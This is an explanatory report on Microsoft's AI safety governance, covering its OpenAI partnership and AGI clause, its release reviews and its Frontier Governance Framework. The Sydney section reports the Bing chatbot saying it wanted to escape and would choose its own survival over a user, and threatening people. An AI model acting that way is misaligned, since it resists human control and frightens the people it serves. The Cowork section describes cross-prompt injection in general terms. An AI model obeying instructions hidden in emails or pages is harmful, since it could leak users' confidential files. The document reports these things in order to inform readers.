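# Microsoft's approach to frontier AI safety, governance and the OpenAI partnership

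## The OpenAI partnership: money, rights and control

Microsoft, an American technology company, develops its own AI models and products and is a major shareholder in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Through Azure, its cloud computing business, it also rents OpenAI and other developers the computing power to train and run their models, and sells customers access to those models. A decision to hold back an OpenAI model on safety grounds can therefore cost Microsoft money as a shareholder, as a supplier of computing power and as a seller of products that use the model.

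Most of the safety questions concern frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be more capable still, matching or exceeding people across most tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI. This matters more because Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the term into their contracts, and until April 2026 reaching AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights or payments.

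### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take outside money but capped what investors could earn, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Microsoft (2019) said the two companies would build supercomputers together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become the "preferred partner" for selling the resulting technology. OpenAI (2019) added that Azure would be its exclusive cloud, and that the technologies it meant to license were "pre-AGI".

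Much of the other evidence on these contracts comes from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026. The record is partial because Musk's lawyers picked the exhibits to support his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, but the emails and memos are the companies' own. Microsoft's motives in 2019 look mostly defensive. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, warned the board that Google had pulled ahead and that building a rival programme without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky", according to GeekWire, a technology news site that followed the trial. Bill Gates still wanted Microsoft to do the work itself.

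The $1 billion investment also gave Microsoft a veto over some OpenAI decisions. GeekWire found among the exhibits an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on "Major Decisions", which needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, counted by capital contributed. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the capital, so it could block any of them. Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, acknowledged in court that its share reached 98% at one point, and testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request. The items GeekWire lists concern corporate structure and money, not which models OpenAI trains or releases. The companies set up a separate joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, for releases of the most capable models.

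In March 2021 Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. That month Microsoft added $10 billion, bringing the total to $13 billion. Azure would now power every OpenAI workload in research, products and the API (which outside developers use to access the models). Microsoft (2023) announced that it would put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products, and that each company could sell the technology independently. OpenAI (2023) instead stressed that the nonprofit still governed the company and that the cap on profits remained.

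Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified about what each company gave the other. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft supplied money, custom supercomputers and cloud services. In return, it received OpenAI's know-how, a licence to sell OpenAI's technology that was exclusive except that OpenAI could sell it too, and income from Azure fees, a profit share and its equity. It could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, a number due to rise to one for every ten OpenAI staff. Nadella said Microsoft wanted so much access because it could not afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. GeekWire reported his testimony that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and wanted to keep building its own knowledge meanwhile.

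The cap on returns restrained Microsoft very little. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, or about seven times. A footnote provided for that figure to rise 20% a year from 2025, which would bring it to about $190 billion after four years.

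### The AGI clause

Under the early contracts, AGI could cut this return short. OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it excluded AGI from its deal with Microsoft. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words.

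OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when a system met the definition of AGI. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, such a system was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property licences and other commercial terms. On this wording, Microsoft would lose any claim to the new system but would presumably keep the older models it had already licensed. Willison (2026) gives a broader reading in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describing Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void". Nadella's testimony that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI technology after AGI does not settle which reading is right.

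Either way, the arrangement was hard to run. Nobody had fixed how to measure "most economically valuable work", and the body that judged whether AGI had been reached belonged to the party that would gain from it. The companies apparently dealt with this by defining AGI by a profit figure. The Information reported in December 2024, in an account that Willison quotes, that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which was about $100 billion.

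This definition had a clear function as a contract term, although people have mocked it for confusing intelligence with profit. If the threshold equaled the most that the early investors could ever collect, OpenAI could not declare AGI until it had systems able to earn enough to pay them in full. The clause would then have protected Microsoft's return at least as much as it protected the public's claim on AGI. It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition or supplemented it, and who would have judged that a system was able to earn $100 billion before it had done so.

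### The renegotiation of October 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop its capped-profit structure and turn the company under its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose. Wetter testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent, so the 2019 veto gave Microsoft bargaining power.

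Microsoft had already given up general cloud exclusivity in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft (2025) confirmed at the time that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue sharing and the exclusive hosting of the API would all run to 2030. The full settlement came on 28 October 2025. Under the terms set out by OpenAI (2025), Microsoft supported the conversion and received a stake of roughly 27%, valued at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole of OpenAI. Microsoft's stake was worth about ten times what it had committed, and its returns were no longer capped.

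OpenAI also contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI could now release some models with open weights, which anyone may download and run, and could serve American national security customers from any cloud.

The AGI clause remained in a weaker form. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights, its exclusive hosting of the API and the revenue share would last until the panel did so. But Microsoft's licence to models and products would now run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies have not published those guardrails. Microsoft's access to research methods, and to models that OpenAI keeps for research or internal use, would end when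 the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

With an outside panel, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own word, which had been the old clause's most obvious defect. The definition of AGI remained as unclear as before. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out at the time that the companies had named neither the panel's members nor its criteria, and Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered no shared definition in a joint podcast. OpenAI also kept control of the timing, because under the published terms the panel would begin work only after OpenAI declared AGI.

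The settlement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, alone or with others. The earlier terms had barred it from doing so until 2030, according to The Decoder. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power. The companies set those limits well above the size of the systems behind the leading models of the day.

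### The two statements of 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, through its own cloud. The same day Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that nothing between them had changed. According to the statement (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, the revenue share continued, and the definition of AGI and the process for determining it stayed the same. Azure also remained the only host for "stateless" API calls, which a model answers without any stored memory of earlier requests.

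The assurance held for two months. The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to sell its products on Amazon's cloud raised a possible breach of the Azure contract, and that Altman and Nadella then negotiated a way out in person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April:

- OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud. Azure remains its primary cloud and gets new products first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.
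- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI. It had been handing over 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.
- OpenAI keeps paying a revenue share to Microsoft through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion.

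These last payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. That reading is sound for the licence and the payments, which both now have fixed end dates. But the announcement covers only models and products, so the public cannot tell whether Microsoft's access to research methods still depends on the expert panel, or whether the panel exists.

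### A worked example: AGI in 2028

If OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that everyone with a say accepts as AGI, what Microsoft would lose depends on which version of the contract is in force.

| | 2019 terms | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares, an expert panel verifies | No decision needed for the licence or the payments |
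| Licence to models and products | No right to the AGI system; older models probably stay licensed | Runs to 2032 and includes the AGI system, but exclusivity ends in 2028 | Runs to 2032, non-exclusive before and after |
| Access to research methods | Not public | Ends in 2028 instead of 2030 | Not public |
| Payments from OpenAI | Probably none on sales of the AGI system | Revenue share ends in 2028, apart from any sums still owing | Revenue share runs through 2030 unless it reaches the cap first |

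The entry on payments under the 2019 terms is an inference from OpenAI's phrase "other commercial terms". The October 2025 entry is qualified because the companies agreed to spread the payments over a longer period but did not publish a schedule. Even so, Microsoft clearly has less to lose from a declaration of AGI than it once did. Under the 2019 terms, it would have lost the most valuable system OpenAI had ever built. Under the October 2025 terms, it would have lost some years of income and exclusivity. Since April 2026, it would lose nothing that the companies have disclosed, and it would profit as a shareholder.

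This change has an advantage and a drawback for safety. OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft no longer has one to dispute the declaration, so both have less to lose by assessing a system's abilities honestly. But the old clause was the only published term that would have excluded the most powerful systems from Microsoft's commercial rights and left their use to a nonprofit board, and no disclosed term has replaced it.

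### Influence without a vote

Altman's firing in November 2023 showed how far the board could act against Microsoft's interests. On Friday the 17th, the directors voted 4–0 to remove him as chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which had no seat on the board. They relied in part on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, who accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Mira Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, telephoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of the decision.

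By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that hiring the team and matching its pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team, and hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would go. On Tuesday the board took Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then for the return, testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

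During the negotiations, Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, formerly head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because both had ties to competitors. GeekWire learned from the unredacted messages that Scott's "strong, strong no" was also about Greene. Neither candidate joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later did. The economist Larry Summers also became a director, although Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought it "too risky" to let Altman's future depend on him. GeekWire's description of the exchange as "something closer to a shadow veto" therefore goes a little far.

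Nadella maintained at trial that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Redmondmag, 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). The chief executive's dismissal supports him as a matter of law, since Microsoft could neither prevent it nor outvote the board members behind it. But Microsoft could still make the dismissal unworkable, because it had the computing power, the licence and the money to offer OpenAI's staff another place to continue their work. A board that dismisses a chief executive over safety needs the company to survive the dismissal, and OpenAI's survival depended heavily on Microsoft.

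After Altman's return, Microsoft accepted an observer seat on OpenAI's board. Its representative could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on matters such as the choice of directors, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting, observer position on OpenAI's board* (2023). Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it no longer thought the role necessary. RCPmag's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board* (2024) attributed the departure to antitrust concerns, which is the likelier reason.

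Before the settlement of October 2025, competition authorities had spent months examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The European Commission decided in 2024 not to apply its merger rules to the partnership, but Zhang reported in July of that year that British and American authorities remained concerned about Microsoft's influence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but that this had not grown into de facto control, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger review. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff published a report in January 2025 on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. They described the consultation, control and exclusivity rights that such deals confer, but reached no legal conclusion on whether Microsoft controlled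 OpenAI.

Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter either, because an advisory jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late and so did not decide the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

### Dependence in 2026

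Since then the contracts have loosened while the sums involved have grown. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total. That is more than Microsoft made in the quarter from Xbox, or from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Early in 2026 Microsoft disclosed a backlog of cloud orders worth $625 billion, of which OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $280 billion. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending connected with OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026.

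Microsoft has meanwhile used its freedom to seek models from sources other than OpenAI. Its Microsoft AI division builds models under the MAI name. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing power. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, sees this as Microsoft reducing its exposure to OpenAI. It does reduce Microsoft's reliance on any one laboratory. It also makes Microsoft an investor in, supplier to and reseller for a second outside developer, whose models it has to judge safe enough to sell.

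## How Microsoft reviews AI before release

### From Tay to the Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft uses an internal review to decide whether an AI product is safe enough to release. It began building this review after a public failure. In March 2016 it launched Tay, a chatbot for 18-to-24-year-olds that talked to people on Twitter. According to the technology news site Neowin, users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, and they fed it hateful lines. Tay also gave offensive answers of its own when people raised taboo subjects.

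Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, according to the BBC's report *Tay*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". He wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. This was a more basic mistake than failing to predict what users would do, because Microsoft had not made sure that a system it had withdrawn stayed offline.

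In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and lawyers who advised its leadership on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up "significant sales" on the committee's advice. The same year Microsoft adopted six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These were too broad to show engineers what to do about a particular product, so in 2019 the company wrote the first version of its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and created the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and reviews high-impact uses.

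The second version, published in 2022, was much more concrete. For example, it required teams to write an impact assessment for each system, setting out whom the system could harm and how. It also led Microsoft to announce at the same time that it would retire facial-analysis features that were supposed to infer people's emotions, gender and age. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and in the next two years issued guidance on newer features such as long-term memory and agents that operate a computer.

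### Copilot Cowork, from risk list to release

Microsoft's current process takes its terms from the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. A product team first maps the risks by working out what could go wrong. It then measures how serious each risk is and how well the safeguards work, and manages the risks by adding or adjusting safeguards. Reviewers check the results before release, and monitoring continues afterwards.

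Microsoft illustrates this with Copilot Cowork, an AI agent in its Microsoft 365 office software that can send emails and schedule meetings for a user. Because Cowork can act on its own, it had to go through a Sensitive Uses review, the extra scrutiny Microsoft gives to high-impact AI. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses. The main risks they identified were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), cross-prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work.

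Cross-prompt injection is the risk most specific to agents. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. While the same attack on a chatbot produces a bad answer, an agent with access to someone's mailbox could send confidential files to a stranger.

Cowork's developers built their own tests for these risks. Microsoft reports that the results showed "a higher degree of resistance" without a loss of performance. It does not publish the scores or say what it compared Cowork with, so outsiders cannot tell how often an attack still works.

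Cowork can reach only the data and functions that its user can already access. It flags suspected injections, refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance, and labels its output as AI-assisted. It must also get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. The approval step is probably the strongest protection, because it works even when the model fails to recognise an attack. The exception weakens this protection, because a user who tells Cowork to answer the morning's routine email has arguably approved the sending in advance. If one of those emails contains a malicious instruction, the model's own caution might be the only thing that stops Cowork from following it.

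Microsoft released Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. It used the time between to collect feedback and check that the safeguards worked in real offices. It also published an application card, which describes the product's intended uses and its limitations.

Monitoring after release depends on good records, and Microsoft's have failed at least once. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. A second, internal logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million log entries for signs of abuse. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and repaired the audit log.

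### What triggers a closer look, and who decides

A Sensitive Uses review is required when the foreseeable use or misuse of a system could do any of the following:

- Have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that prioritises patients for healthcare.
- Cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory might.
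- Restrict human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that could discourage people from assembling.

None of these criteria mentions autonomy, and Microsoft does not say which of them Cowork met. Yet more than 30% of cases in the latest year involved agents or other autonomous features. The review has apparently become a general check on new capabilities as well as dangerous uses. In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI added an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives teams early guidance on features that formal policy does not yet cover.

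Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using the user's health records, fits the criteria more obviously. Its reviewers worried that users would leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before a limited American release in May 2026.

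Microsoft founded the AI Red Team in 2018 and keeps it independent of the groups whose products it attacks. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. That is only about one operation for every 25 generative AI reviews, although the two counts cover slightly different periods. Microsoft presumably releases most products based mainly on their own developers' tests, supported by central benchmarks and some outside evaluators.

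The Responsible AI Council sits above the reviewers and meets quarterly under Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors. In 2023 Microsoft described the Council as the place where leaders confront difficult questions, but the company has not published a rule on who may block a release when a product team and its reviewers disagree.

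### What the numbers leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in that year. Nearly 30% of the year's cases were custom systems for particular customers, most often in healthcare.

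These figures show how much work the reviewers do, but not whether their reviews change much. Microsoft's account of its release reviews does not include the number of products that reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for more work. All of its case studies of pre-release review are of products it later released. Horvitz's remark about lost sales and the retired facial-analysis features show that Microsoft has sometimes said no, but not how often it does so now, if at all.

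Microsoft employees start a review by answering a short set of factual questions about their product, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements that apply. This makes 2,500 reviews a year manageable and spares minor features the scrutiny given to a product that offers medical advice. However, a wrong answer could keep a risky product out of the stricter review. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to catch such errors, but it has not published how many they find.

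### The 2026 redesign of the Standard

In 2026 Microsoft announced that it had rebuilt the Standard. The older version suited products in which one model did one job, but a single product may now combine several models, some from other companies, with tools, memory and the ability to act. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) argues that reviewers therefore have to consider how these parts interact as well as how each behaves alone.

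The new Standard has a chapter for each of Microsoft's two roles. The Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft builds, including custom work for customers. The Deployer Chapter, which is new, covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft makes available to its employees or the public. Teams must check what the original developer says about an application, assess the risks of their own use, and record any remaining risk and the reason for going ahead. They may not deploy an application for any use that Microsoft has classified as restricted.

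The Developer Chapter's core requirements apply to every product of a given type. The first is to "know" the technology by finding out whether it has features or uses that call for extra scrutiny. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or frontier models covered by a separate framework. Microsoft can therefore change its rules for agents, for example, without rewriting the whole Standard. It consulted more than 80 employees from over 30 teams on the design and compared it with more than 100 enacted or proposed laws.

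One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, governs open-ended conversation with systems that remember users and adapt to them. It requires techniques to prevent a system from behaving as if it were human, and limits meant to keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it. It also gives young people stronger protection. Three years earlier, Microsoft had seen an example of why such rules were needed.

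### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, two weeks after expanding its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft (2023) later told the British government that it had tested the product extensively beforehand. It said that the two companies had red-teamed the model together, a team of experts had attacked the application over many rounds, and other testers had looked for harm that might arise in ordinary use.

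The first users soon found behaviour that this testing had not prevented. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to the chatbot for two hours. According to Fortune (2023), it wrote that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with Roose, who was "not happily married". Mollman (2023) reports that the conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Other replies were threatening. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's hidden instructions, got it to write that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

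Microsoft blamed long conversations, which could confuse the model, and limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The limit was crude but sensible, because it ended most conversations before they could drift that far, though it did not change what the model could write. On 22 February, less than a week after these fixes, Microsoft brought the chatbot to its phone apps but kept the waiting list, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023).

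Microsoft could have known about the problem some three months before the launch. In November 2022 Deepa Gupta, a user in India, described a very similar encounter on the company's public support forum. Sydney had told Gupta "you are irrelevant and doomed", and called his plan to report it "a useless action", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply*. Either nobody responsible for the release read the complaint, or they did not think it serious enough to delay the product.

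### The India test and the Deployment Safety Board

Gupta's complaint also raises the question of which model Microsoft was testing in India and who had approved it. The Deployment Safety Board, whose processes Microsoft and OpenAI established in 2021, was supposed to clear such models first. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a later product. Staff from both companies then prepared evidence on the risks and safeguards for the board. Afterwards, Microsoft separately reviewed the finished product. It cited GPT-4 as a model that had been through the joint process.

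Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 *New York Times* article, republished by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop the wider release.

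Microsoft's account has changed over time:

- In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement left open which model was running there by 2022.
- In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw denied Kokotajlo's claims. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models at all, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved GPT-4 before its first release in early 2023.
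- In April 2026 it confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The confirmation followed a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

Madhyamam is a regional Indian outlet, and its report is weak evidence for such a complete reversal, but the central claim does not depend on it. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of how Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test. An employee took her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode "was kind of completely ignored".

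Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 during Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent and said the companies needed safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch also reported that the deployment was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

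Together, these accounts make it likely that Microsoft bypassed the joint review. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the Indian test. It also warned Microsoft about the risks of launching the Bing chatbot early, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft went ahead both times. If Kokotajlo is right, the board also failed a second time, when it already had evidence of strange behaviour and could still have asked for a delay.

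The Deployment Safety Board's current role is unclear. Microsoft's 2026 description of its release reviews does not mention the board, and Microsoft and OpenAI have not announced whether it still exists after the changes to their partnership.

### Objections from employees

A month after the Bing launch, Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product designers put the AI principles into practice. The newsletter *Platformer* reported in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 had cut it to roughly seven. In a recording from that reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told staff that Scott and Nadella were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

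Microsoft replied that it remained committed to responsible AI and had been adding people to this work for six years, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. The Office survived. Moving specialists into product teams can be reasonable, but they then answer to managers who want to ship the product. Montgomery's remark also shows a tension at the top, because Scott, one of the executives pushing for speed, co-chairs the Council that oversees the reviews.

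Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, tested the complaint channels more directly. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a flaw in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. He published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, then deleted the letter because, he said, Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state.

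Microsoft said it had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass the safety filters in its own image products. It also said he should have used its internal channels before going public. OpenAI likewise found that the technique did not bypass its safeguards.

In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board with a second complaint, that Copilot Designer produced disturbing images in response to ordinary requests. This was harder to dismiss than his first complaint because it did not depend on any special technique. CNBC reported that the prompt "car accident" had produced sexualised pictures of women beside wrecked cars, and "pro-choice" had produced demons and violent scenes with infants. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to rate its Android app for adults only. He also asked the board's Environmental,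 Social, and Public Policy Committee to order an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had strong internal channels for reporting them. It kept Copilot Designer available but within days blocked several of the prompts that Jones and CNBC had highlighted. Blocking a few phrases does not reliably fix the underlying problem, since users can often get similar images by rewording a request. In 2026 Microsoft reported that it had updated its whistleblower policy to address concerns about AI, but it did not describe the changes.

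## The Frontier Governance Framework and Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard covers all its AI. A separate policy for its most capable models, the Frontier Governance Framework, deals with dangers to national security and public safety, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

### From Seoul to the framework

The framework began with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made these voluntarily around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to set out how they would manage severe risks from their models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works with Microsoft, lists the usual components of such frameworks. A developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds that call for closer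 scrutiny or stronger safeguards, and tests whether its models have reached them. It adds safeguards to any model that could otherwise enable serious harm, and decides how the company will govern these risks.

Microsoft published the first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. It tracked three high-risk capabilities. The first two were helping an attacker with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and helping an attacker with highly destructive cyberattacks. The third was advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research.

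A year later, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, Microsoft added two more risks. Loss of control means that a model can undermine people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down, and harmful manipulation means that it can distort human behaviour or beliefs at scale. In the change log, Microsoft links the revision to the EU's GPAI Code of Practice and to new laws in California and New York, so regulators probably influenced the additions more than Microsoft's own reviews did.

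### Which models Microsoft screens

The process starts with a leading indicator assessment, a screening test for whether a model is capable enough to need a closer look. Microsoft runs it on any model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act. It also screens models that it has "substantially" fine-tuned, meaning the fine-tuning used more than one third as much computing power as the original training.

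The 2025 version covered any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them. The new scope is wider in one respect, because the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the old figure. But it no longer includes models because of their expected capabilities. In 2025, Microsoft described the link between computing power and performance as imperfect, and developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing. A highly capable model could now stay below the legal thresholds and avoid the screening.

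The screening measures six general abilities:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long texts
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score under 70%, because leading models are hard to compare on a test where they all score near the maximum. Each benchmark must also measure an advanced ability rather than a particular application, and have enough questions to even out random variation. Microsoft runs the tests during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months.

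None of this tests for a dangerous capability directly. The assumption is that a model without strong scientific reasoning, for example, could do little to help design a weapon. That is reasonable for a general-purpose model, but weaker for one that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else. Microsoft intends to move to more direct tests as they improve.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. In 2025 Microsoft defined the phrase as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier results in most of them. Under that definition, a model that only matched its rivals would not have received the deeper assessment, no matter how dangerous they had all become. The 2026 version removes the definition without replacing it, so Microsoft has more room to decide case by case.

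### The deeper assessment and the four risk levels

In the deeper assessment, Microsoft tries to find the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers may fine-tune it on the dangerous task, connect it to useful tools, or have several copies work together, because a determined attacker might do the same. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

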